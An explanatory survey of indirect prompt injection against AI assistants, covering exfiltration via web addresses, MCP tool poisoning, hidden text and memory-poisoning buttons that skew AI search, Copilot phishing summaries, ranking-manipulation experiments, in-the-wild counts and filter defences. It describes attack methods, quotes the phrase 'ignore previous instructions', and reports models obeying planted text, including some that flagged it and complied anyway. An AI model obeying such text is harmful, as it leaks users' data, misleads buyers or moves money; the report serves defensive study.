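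OpenAI repaired the flaw and stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. In January 2026 Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, an attack that got around this rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, one for each letter or digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. ChatGPT had not altered any address, so the rule did not apply. Radware also used ChatGPT's memory to make the attack last beyond one conversation. OpenAI fixed these flaws before Radware published them.

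Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could leak data even through emails sent only to the user, which it could send without asking for approval. Willison (2026), discussing a May 2026 report by the security company PromptArmor, explains that these emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened one, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. OneDrive can also create download links that work without a further login, so a request that carried only a link could let an attacker download a large document in full.

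An outsider can benefit from a user's private data without receiving any of it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a seller who knew nothing about the user planted instructions that got the assistant to match the seller's product to the user's private notes and preferences, then use those details in its sales pitch. In replays, correctly matching the product to the user's circumstances had more effect than adding detail about the product. Blocking suspicious web addresses would not prevent this. The experiments took place in research environments with simulated shoppers, whereas the ChatGPT and Copilot Cowork findings concern products in use.

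### Instructions in the tool's own description

Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced. A service that follows MCP offers tools, each with a name and a description. The assistant puts these descriptions into the model's context so the model can choose the right tool for a request.

Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) calls this tool poisoning. For example, the description of a supposed currency converter could also direct the model to read a private file and include its contents in the request. The user normally sees only the tool's name or a short summary. The model reads the full description when choosing a tool, so the planted text can affect it even if it never calls the poisoned tool.

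```
tool names and descriptions * --+
user's request -----------------+--> context --> model --> tool call
emails, pages and files * ------+

 *  a stranger's text can enter here
```

Checking a tool before installing it is not enough, because whoever runs the service can change the tool's description later. Researchers call this a "rug pull". A company might approve a harmless calendar tool in March, and by April its description could contain hostile instructions that nobody approved. The assistant could reduce this risk by storing the approved description and asking for approval again if it changes, though that would not help if the original was malicious.

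Microsoft describes tool poisoning as a scenario that researchers have identified and reports no theft from a customer. Chu counts seven peer-reviewed papers on the protocol's security, which shows that researchers take the problem seriously but not how often criminals carry out such attacks.

### Browsers that act for the user

AI browsers combine many of these powers. The assistant can read any page the user opens and may be able to click and type on sites where the user is logged in, so a hostile page could misuse the user's account on another site without the password. Cato Networks' trick with web addresses worked on such browsers. Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, adds the example of ShadowPrompt, a flaw in the Claude browser extension, and cites it as confirmation that attackers are actively exploiting such weaknesses. The flaw shows that a released product was vulnerable,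 but its discovery is not evidence that anyone has used it against the public.

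## How can outsiders change what AI search and summaries tell people?

People who write the sources an AI assistant uses can influence its answers, even if the assistant cannot click, send or remember anything. Suppose someone asks a search assistant to recommend a camera. A manufacturer could hide text on its camera's product page that tells the model to recommend it. It could reword the visible description until models tend to rank the camera first. Or it could publish an article about a camera test that never took place and wait for assistants to repeat the result.

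Only the hidden text is clearly a prompt injection. The reworded description contains no instructions for the model, and the article is false. A filter for planted instructions may catch the hidden text, but it has little to detect in the description and nothing in the article.

### Hidden text on a review page

In December 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's two-month-old web search with a fake page of camera reviews. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT's answers about the camera matched the reviews. When the page also contained hidden text asking for a favourable verdict, ChatGPT gave one even though the visible reviews were negative. The Star (2025) adds that a large block of hidden praise could have the same effect without any instruction.

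Greshake and colleagues had already made Bing Chat summarise search results falsely in 2023, so Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* is wrong to call the Guardian's case the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. OpenAI did not comment on the case but said it had measures in place.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft described web page buttons that alter the memory of a visitor's AI assistant. Clicking one opens the assistant with a request to summarise the page already typed in. The companies behind the buttons had added a second request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

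```
click on button --> prepared request --> assistant saves note in memory

|

v
                           later question -----> context --> model --> answer
```

Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers checked links to AI assistants in email traffic for requests meant to influence an assistant's memory. They found at least 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several requests promoted health or financial sites. The most aggressive ones put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory.

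The researchers traced the practice to free software that adds such buttons to a website. Its makers market it as a way to get cited in future AI answers. Companies in unrelated industries were using similar wording from this common source, which makes the count more convincing evidence of a trend.

The study does not show how well the method works, because it doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a poorly chosen supplier, are hypothetical. The 50 collected examples came only from links in email, so they cannot show how common the buttons are across the web.

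Many of the companies' sites had comment sections or forums. Microsoft warns that an assistant with a saved note telling it to trust a site might also trust whatever strangers write there, which the company did not intend.

### Phishing notices in Copilot's email summaries

Planted text can also make an assistant show its user a scam. In *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso describes how it got Microsoft 365 Copilot to add a false security alert to the summary of an otherwise ordinary business email. The alert described a sign-in from an unknown device and included a link for securing the account. If the planted instructions were hidden, the employee would see a normal email and then a warning in Copilot's own panel.

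Permiso compared three places where an employee can ask for a summary:

- **The Summarize button in Outlook** refused when the planted text was obvious. With a longer and more natural email it usually gave a normal summary, though parts of the planted text sometimes appeared.
- **The Copilot chat pane in Outlook** was generally more cautious and ignored the text or refused to follow it. In some email programs it complied.
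- **Copilot in Teams** was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's addition at the end.

Permiso doesn't report how many trials it ran, so the ranking is only a rough guide. It is consistent with Rehberger's finding that Copilot's security policies varied between programs, and an employee whose request fails in Outlook may try Teams instead.

In one test, the planted text also made Copilot put the content of recent Teams messages into the link, so clicking the link could have leaked that content. Microsoft therefore classified the flaw, CVE-2026-26133, as information disclosure. STAR Labs lists a severity score of 7.1 and no known exploitation. CISA also recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 16 March, according to GCVE (2026). Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January, and Microsoft reproduced it five days later and finished fixing it on 11 March.

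### The first ranking experiments

Businesses have long adapted their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimisation. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) proposed an equivalent for AI search, generative engine optimization, in *GEO*. They wanted to help website owners, who lose visitors when a search engine answers the question itself.

They assembled 10,000 queries, each with the text of the top five Google results. A model rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways, for example by adding statistics or simplifying the language. GPT-3.5 then answered the query from the five pages, and the researchers measured how much of the answer cited the rewritten one. Their main measure gives more weight to sentences near the beginning:

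```
visibility = sum of [ words(s) * e^(-position(s) / n) ] / words in the answer
```

The sum covers every sentence *s* that cites the page, and *n* is the number of sentences in the answer. In a five-sentence answer, the first sentence counts for 82 per cent of its length and the last for 37 per cent. The researchers then scaled the results so that the five pages' shares totalled 100.

Adding quotations worked best, raising a page's average share from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent. Marketers often quote this result as a promise of "up to 40%" more visibility. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) explains that the result doesn't mean a page will get more readers or be more likely to be found, because all five pages were already in the model's context. Gains also came at other pages' expense. When pages added citations,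 the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1 per cent while the top-ranked page lost 30.3 per cent.

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, promoted a product with text that looked like gibberish to a person. They wrote a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked Llama-2, an openly available model, for an affordable one. A program added a row of placeholder characters to one machine's entry, then repeatedly swapped them for others that made the model more likely to list that machine first. After 100 rounds, the model put the $199 machine, which it had almost never recommended before, at the top of its list.

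The effect depended on the order of the catalogue. When the researchers shuffled it before each of 200 tests, the machine's rank rose in about 40 per cent of them and stayed the same in nearly all the rest. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the gibberish hurt about as often as it helped once the catalogue was shuffled. Shuffling the catalogue while the program was still choosing the characters made the gibberish more reliable. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini do not give to outsiders.

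Readable instructions proved more practical. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected real manufacturers' pages for eight competing brands in each of 50 product categories. They chose the product that a model normally ranked lowest and had another language model write an injection for its page, test it and improve on the best attempts. The table gives the average number of places the product gained, out of a maximum of about seven.

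| Model that made the recommendation | Places gained | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than the weaker GPT-3.5, which fits the pattern Zverev and colleagues found in their separation tests. Injections that the researchers had written for GPT-4 Turbo, and repeated 15 times on each page, still worked on Sonar, a commercial model that reads the web. This result is the most relevant to real search, although the researchers gave Sonar the pages' addresses, so it did not have to find them.

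### When every seller does it

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested search products that people were using. They published pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera in 34.0 per cent of cases without an injection and in 59.4 per cent when its page contained one, in the form of a hidden paragraph. It recommended the real cameras in 57.9 per cent of cases, so the injection was enough to offset the advantage of a well-known brand.

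The planted text could be on a different site from the product it promoted. A page with no visible connection to an invented newspaper made Bing cite only that newspaper in up to a quarter of attempts, and Bing didn't mention the page in 80 per cent of the successes. A company could therefore promote itself this way and deny responsibility. The technique worked best when the page came last in the search results that Bing read, whereas sites in ordinary search compete to come first.

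Nestaas and colleagues also varied how many of four competing sellers used injections. Each seller got more recommendations by using them, whatever the others did. But when all four used them, each got fewer recommendations than if none had. In that case, Claude 3 Opus, tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. Economists call the sellers' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Sellers cannot easily agree to stop, since each one gains by cheating and can hide the injection in white text.

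The researchers' queries named the website that hosted most of their pages, which a real shopper would not do. To check that naming the site was not essential, they planted a claim in a footnote on their own laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly in searches for the laboratory. The claim affected both Bing and Perplexity. Microsoft acknowledged the findings and said it was building further protections.

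### Tuned descriptions on GPT-6, Gemini and Grok

All four experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test in November on ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok in Expert mode. They published pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, with the same specifications and nearly the same price but different descriptions and customer reviews. One version had the original text, and a different optimisation method produced each of the other five.

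CORE, a method that repeatedly rewrites text according to how models rank it, produced the version that came first for 76.3 per cent of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5 per cent on Grok and 66.3 per cent on Gemini. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17 per cent of the time. Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT's own rankings in the last stage of tuning, so the ChatGPT figure may overstate how well the method works. Its success on Grok and Gemini suggests that the advantage carries over between products.

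CORE's advantage did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the descriptions as plain text without web access. It ranked CORE's version last on average and chose the original most often. Link order also affected the results. In a separate test with equal prices, CORE's version came first on ChatGPT for 73.8 per cent of brands with the links in one order and 93.8 per cent with the order reversed.

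The site screened submissions for hidden characters and malicious content aimed at AI systems, so the winning text presumably contained no injection that a filter would catch. It also seems to have relied little on invented figures. An automatic check flagged the descriptions of 86 of the 400 rewritten products for unsupported numbers, and 80 of those came from a method that adds statistics. But the check did not cover claims without numbers or the reviews, which CORE had also rewritten. Martinez notes that CORE can produce fabricated reviews.

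Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the addresses of the pages or the brand, so their test shows how an assistant chooses among pages it has been sent to, not whether it would find them. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test on 171,003 documents that included the search step. In that test, rewriting a page's main text reduced its chance of a final citation by about 6 per cent, because the new wording made the page harder to retrieve. In another test, C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a significant gain, and gains shrank as more sellers used the same method. These experiments don't support a marketer's promise of first place in ChatGPT.

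### False pages without any injection

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened and put Germain first. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The interviewer then searched for traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, another of Germain's inventions, and Google's AI Overview described two officers who do not exist.

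The test was easy because Germain's page had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. A Business Insider reporter later published a rival claim but failed to displace him. Germain thinks this was because his own site, the BBC's story and several blogs had already repeated his name, even though the BBC said the claim was untrue. A false claim about a well-known camera would have to compete with many genuine reviews.

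Commercial questions, such as those about a new medical product or a local lawyer, can be just as sparsely covered. Germain says he found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the company had put online. He also mentions a study in which about 44 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to "best" questions cited an article in which a company ranked itself first. Such articles may be honest, but they are not independent reviews.

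A false customer-service number could spread in the same way. A fraudster might post text online containing only an airline's name and the fraudster's own phone number. An assistant that retrieved the text could give the number as the airline's, and a passenger who called it might read out card details to the fraudster.

Even better injection filters cannot solve this problem, because they detect text that tries to direct the model, and these pages only make claims. A sentence giving a false number has the same form as one giving the real number, so a filter would need a way to check which is correct. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would repeat the false number, because it is designed to use facts from retrieved pages. A search company can instead compare independent sources, favour official sites or keep doubtful pages out of retrieval. Comparison works best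 for facts that many sites report, such as who is president, and poorly for questions on which honest sources disagree, such as which camera to buy.

### Google's spam rules

Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they knew of the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search rules. Schwartz gives both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating the system into ranking content highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search.

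PPC Land (2026) notes that the update only applies existing rules to AI answers. Those rules already banned white text on a white background and other hidden content meant to influence search. Google enforces them with automated systems and human reviewers, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

This gives Google a clear basis for acting against hidden instructions, even when they fail. It helps less against a well-written false article. For example, the rules list pages of telephone numbers "without substantial added value" as spam, but a single wrong number on an ordinary-looking contact page does not fit that description. Google also penalizes pages after they have broken the rules, and a scam page may need only a few days to work. Google's rules do not apply to ChatGPT or Copilot, although a business that depends on Google for visitors has a reason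 to obey them everywhere.

### One answer in place of ten links

When a false page appears in a list of links, the reader sees the name of the site and several competing results, and can tell that a man who calls himself the champion is writing on his own website. An assistant restates the claim in its own words, often next to true statements from better sources. Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw for Permiso, argues in eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but do not extend this distrust to AI summaries. This is plausible, but it is a researcher's opinion, not the result of a user study.

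The available figures measure behaviour and citations more than belief. Germain says that Google now sends up to 70 per cent less traffic to other sites for certain kinds of search. If people stop at the AI answer, they never see the page that would have made them doubt it. But fewer visits don't prove that people believe the answer, since many may have had a trivial question. A direct test would show the same false claim to one group in an AI answer and to another in a list of links, then compare how many in each group believed it.

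Readers who do check the sources may still be misled, and a link beside a sentence does not prove that the sentence is true. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. In a 2026 study of AI Overviews, about 11 per cent of 98,020 claims were judged insufficiently supported. The two studies' methods differ too much to show how far the products have improved.

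AI search also draws on pages that users of ordinary search would rarely see. In another study that Martinez reviews, 53 per cent of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in Google's top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27 per cent did not appear in the top hundred. Some of these sites may be excellent, but an outsider who could never reach Google's first page of ordinary results may still be able to influence the AI Overview shown above them.

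The sources also change quickly. Over two months, only 18 per cent of the pages cited in AI Overviews stayed the same, compared with 45 per cent in ordinary results. A company checking whether an assistant gives out a false helpline number would have to ask repeatedly and in different words, because the next customer may not get the same answer.

### Where marketing becomes an attack

The researchers who developed these methods disagree about whether using them is wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues present optimisation as a fair response by website owners who cannot see how an AI search engine uses their work. Kumar and Lakkaraju call promoting a product a "more benign" use of a technique that others developed to make models produce harmful text, but they warn that it could distort competition. Their own example is hard to call benign for the buyer, because it put a $199 coffee machine at the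 top of a list for someone who had asked for an affordable one.

Microsoft treats the memory buttons as an attack and compares them to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements the user never agreed to. The buttons' makers sell them as a growth technique. Microsoft has the better argument, because a visitor who clicks for a summary has not agreed to a lasting change in the assistant's advice, and the button's label conceals that change.

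Martinez proposes four tests for legitimate optimisation. The rewritten text must keep the facts true, use only genuine statistics and reviews, contain no hidden commands to the model, and disclose its commercial purpose without inventing faults in competitors. Reorganising a page or adding a verified source would normally pass. The memory buttons fail because they contain hidden commands, while the hot dog article contains no commands but fails because it makes false claims.

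Nestaas and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate manipulation from ordinary search optimisation. Models tend to favour text that closely matches the user's question, so they may favour a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" when someone searches for exactly that. Ordinary search optimisation encourages such matching. To decide whether the claim is manipulation, a search company would have to find out whether the phones are the best and cheapest.

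Martinez's tests are still useful for judging a page, but only the ban on hidden commands is easy to enforce automatically. The other tests require someone to check facts, reviews or motives. Martinez warns that an overly strict filter could penalise small businesses that honestly describe their products, while a lax one would favour whoever can publish the most text.

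## How common are these attacks outside research?

Thousands of web pages contain instructions for AI systems. Most of these instructions seem meant to confuse or deter the programs that collect web content, and very few are attempts to obtain private data. Criminals have begun to set traps for AI agents too, but there are no reported victims of the known flaws in office assistants.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

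Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They used a program to find 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Many matches were tutorials or news articles about the subject, so two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups.

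Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI system. They were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses. Further searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Those searches were limited to pages with known phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common planted text is.

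The table shows the purposes of the planted instructions. Some instructions have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not use this page for training |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | Include a give-away phrase in a job application |
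| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secret keys |

Site operators wrote about 81 per cent of the instructions in Common Crawl, and only 2 per cent came from visitors, for example in comments. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to an AI crawler may only want it to stop copying the site. One of their examples combines a request for random numbers with a warning against training on the page.

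Much of the text is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of the instructions. About 70 per cent of the instructions are in places that browsers don't display, such as code comments or the technical headers that a server sends with a page. A header can influence an assistant only if the product passes it to the model. The texts also tend to stay online. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained planted text at that time.

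### What a search for phrases misses

A phrase search finds only explicit instructions in familiar wording. It would have missed EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI, and it misses most instructions in other languages, in code or in images. Common Crawl also leaves out private mailboxes and most pages behind a login, and a site can show planted text only to AI agents. The count is therefore a minimum, and it is most likely to omit attacks by skilled attackers, who have good reason to avoid phrases that filters look for.

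Anyone who reads the total as a number of attacks makes the opposite mistake, since so many of the texts are site owners' defences.

The search method also affects what the texts seem to have in common. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the texts contain an order for the model to abandon its task, and suggest that defenders start with this pattern. But such orders were prominent among their search phrases, so the figure is a poor guide to texts worded differently.

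### How often models complied

The researchers also tested whether the planted texts work. They chose 100 different texts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, and the researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

| Form of the page | Model followed the planted text | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
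| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, for the three smallest models on plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so a model is more likely to treat the passage as ordinary content. The low rates for HTML code and full responses are partly misleading, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. The snapshots give a fairer comparison because they seldom caused a failure, and models still complied much less often with them than with plain text.

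The two commercial models, including GPT-5.4, followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials. In six cases across all the models, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway.

Most of these texts were crude, and nobody had adapted them to the models in the test. The injections that Pfrommer and colleagues refined for product pages worked far more often, though on older models. The summarising task also doesn't show how often an assistant with tools would send an email or make a payment.

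### Reports from Google and security companies

In April 2026 Google published its own search of Common Crawl. Google also started with known phrases, then had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. It found pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

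Google detected 32 per cent more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google expects attempts to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more for an attacker and criminals are using AI to cut their costs.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a dozen live cases. Several involved money, including one text that directed an AI agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account and another that directed an agent to buy running shoes. The most elaborate page advertised military glasses at a false discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement.

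Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, writes that attackers have "actively weaponized" the technique, but it knows of no case in which a page using it fooled an ad checker in use. The most common aim in its data was irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, though it doesn't give a total. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

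The two studies differ on how often the text is hidden. Visible text made up 37.8 per cent of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data, whereas Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 visible instructions. A filter that looked only for hidden text would therefore do badly on Unit 42's collection but well on Khodayari and colleagues'.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Forcepoint also searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so its search too could miss attacks worded differently.

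### Getting planted text retrieved

Most experiments do not test whether an attacker could get planted text retrieved. In a typical test, the user asks about the latest email, and the researchers have made sure that it is the malicious one.

Chang and colleagues instead used 100 ordinary questions for each of their document collections. Their planted text reliably reached the top five results only when it began with tokens chosen by computer. To choose them, a program generated 5,000 random openings, measured how closely each matched the question, and kept the best fifth. It then made the tokens in those openings more likely to appear in the next batch, and repeated the process up to 30 times:

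```
new chance of a token at a position =
    0.45 * old chance + 0.55 * its share among the best openings
```

If a token had a 10 per cent chance of appearing first and 30 per cent of the best openings began with it, its chance rose to 21 per cent. The whole search cost about $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's embedding models.

The researchers then tested complete attacks on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They wrote ten likely questions and planted one email for each, which opened with the chosen tokens and the question. An assistant running on GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98 per cent of trials, but ran the attacker's program in only 2 per cent. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, they ran the program in 80 per cent of trials. The researchers suspect that the agent that ran the program trusted the agent that passed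 it on, and never saw the email.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a real attacker would have to know or guess which embedding model the product uses. Openings built with a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10 per cent of the time when tested on an OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that also match keywords or re-sort the results with a second program, and either step might stop the attack.

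### Frauds and thefts in 2026

Real attackers have used search rankings as a simpler way to get their pages retrieved. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns against AI agents, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results, and they hid instructions for the agents where a person would not see them.

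The attackers used the documentation site to ask agents for 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects that they kept the sum low to stay within agents' spending limits. SC Media reports that the attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none of that amount, so there is no confirmed victim.

Lists of AI incidents can record cases like this as losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that the campaigns Zscaler reported resulted in financial losses. SearchLeak was a researchers' proof of concept that Microsoft had patched before they revealed it, according to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*. Yet another OECD entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, treats the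 harm as having already happened. Headlines can mislead in the same way. ReLeak was Cato's research, but TechRadar called it a "campaign" by "hackers". Counting incidents from such sources would give too high a figure.

Prompt injection led to a reported theft on 4 May 2026, though not from a search or office assistant. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, explains that a user of the social network X sent the chatbot Grok a message in Morse code, which got it to authorise a cryptocurrency transfer. AMBCrypto, in *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit*, values the stolen tokens at $155,000 to $180,000. The attacker wrote to Grok directly, so this was not an indirect injection, but it shows that thieves will use prompt injection when an AI system controls money. Such a theft is easy to notice because cryptocurrency transfers are usually public, whereas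 the theft of an email leaves no public record.

### What "no known exploitation" proves

Data theft through an office assistant could leave traces with the assistant's maker, the customer and the attacker. The attacker has the clearest record, because the stolen data arrives in their own server logs.

The customer may see little evidence of an attack. In SearchLeak, the employee's browser requested an image from Bing, and only the long address would have looked odd. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data never crossed the customer's network. In Reprompt, an investigator who found the link could not have used it to work out what the attacker had taken.

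The product's maker is in the best position to find past attacks, because it can search its records for the same pattern once researchers have reported a flaw. This works only if it kept the relevant logs and earlier attackers used a recognisable version of the attack. "No known exploitation" therefore means that nobody has found evidence of an attack, and how much weight it deserves depends on how thoroughly the maker searched.

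An invented example shows what the lack of reports can rule out. Suppose every theft has an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery:

```
1,000 thefts:  chance that nobody discovers any = 0.99^1000 = 0.004%
   20 thefts:  chance that nobody discovers any = 0.99^20   = 82%
```

On these assumptions, the lack of reports would be strong evidence against mass theft but almost no evidence against a few targeted thefts. However, discoveries may not be independent. If a method leaves no trace that anyone checks, a thousand thefts could be as likely to go unnoticed as one.

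Providers can also miss break-ins to their own systems. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique false secret such as a password. Later attempts to use the secrets indicated that three providers had been breached without knowing it. These breaches did not involve prompt injection, but a company could use the same method to look for thefts from its assistant by leaving a false password in a mailbox and watching for attempts to use it.

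Researchers' discoveries would outnumber reported crimes even if criminals were active, because researchers publish their work, sometimes for a reward, while criminals hide theirs. Criminals may also have had little need for the technique, since ordinary phishing still works and Google notes that AI systems have often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. The web searches support this second explanation, because they found mostly crude texts. But they cover only the public web, and attacks would reach an office assistant mainly through email, so the case that attacks on office assistants are rare depends almost entirely on the absence of reports.

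### The arithmetic of scale

Even a low rate of success can produce many cases when a product has hundreds of millions of users. The figures below are illustrative. They assume a billion search requests a day, five retrieved pages per request and a compliance rate of 1 per cent. If the retrieved pages were a random sample of Common Crawl, about 40 requests in a million would include a page with planted text:

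```
requests per day * share meeting planted text * compliance rate
1,000,000,000    * 0.00004                    * 0.01           = 400 per day
```

In most of these 400 cases, the result would be a spoiled answer. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were requests for secrets. At that rate, an assistant would obey a request to reveal data about once every three days, and it might have nothing private to reveal.

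Search results are not a random sample, though. Planted text is less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, which could put the real figure well below 400. But an attacker who gets one page into the results for a popular question could push the figure far higher. If people ask the question 200,000 times a day and the page reaches the model half the time, the attack would succeed 1,000 times a day at the same compliance rate.

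### One design for millions of users

Mass deployment also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose a planted text has a 1 per cent chance of getting past an assistant's protections. If 1,000 companies used 1,000 unrelated assistants, it would work at about ten of them. If they all used the same assistant, it would probably work at none, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it would work at all 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but with a shared assistant, every company could lose data at once.

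An attacker can improve those odds by buying a subscription and testing texts on it. With 100 independent texts, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and does not need to send the others. In transfer tests by Chang and colleagues, openings built for one embedding model often failed on an unrelated one, which suggests that variety offers some protection. Customers of the same product also have different files and settings, which affect what the assistant retrieves, and a model can respond differently to the same text.

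Because all users share the same design, the maker can protect everyone with one repair on its servers, but until then every user is exposed, often for months. The maker can also watch for the same text arriving in many mailboxes, as spam filters do, and block it. An attacker who can exploit a flaw therefore has a reason to use it on only a few valuable targets, and such thefts are the least likely to be discovered.

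## How well do filters, marking and training keep planted instructions out?

Companies try to keep suspicious pages away from the model, detect instructions in the text that gets through, mark that text as untrusted, and train the model to ignore orders in it. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic, because they reduce the chance that an attack succeeds but cannot guarantee that it fails. They often stop nearly every attack in a fixed test set, but do much worse against attackers who know how the defence works and keep trying.

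### Filtering pages before the model reads them

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter between the search step and the model. The filter gives each of the 100 best-matching pages a risk score based on three numbers that measure the page's relevance to the question (*r*), signs of ranking manipulation, such as repeated search terms (*a*), and how closely its wording resembles an instruction (*i*).

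```
risk = S( b0 + b1*r + b2*a + b3*i + b4*a*r + b5*i*r )
```

*S* converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the program learns the weights *b* from examples. The last two terms let a suspicious sign count differently on a highly relevant page. The filter skips every page that scores above 0.974 and works down the ranking until it has ten pages for the model.

The researchers tested the filter with 300 questions on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, using four types of planted page for each question. With BM25, a standard keyword ranking method, the planted page reached the top ten in 94 per cent of cases without the filter and 16 per cent with it. Two other ranking methods gave similar results. The filter hardly changed the quality of the rankings when there were no planted pages.

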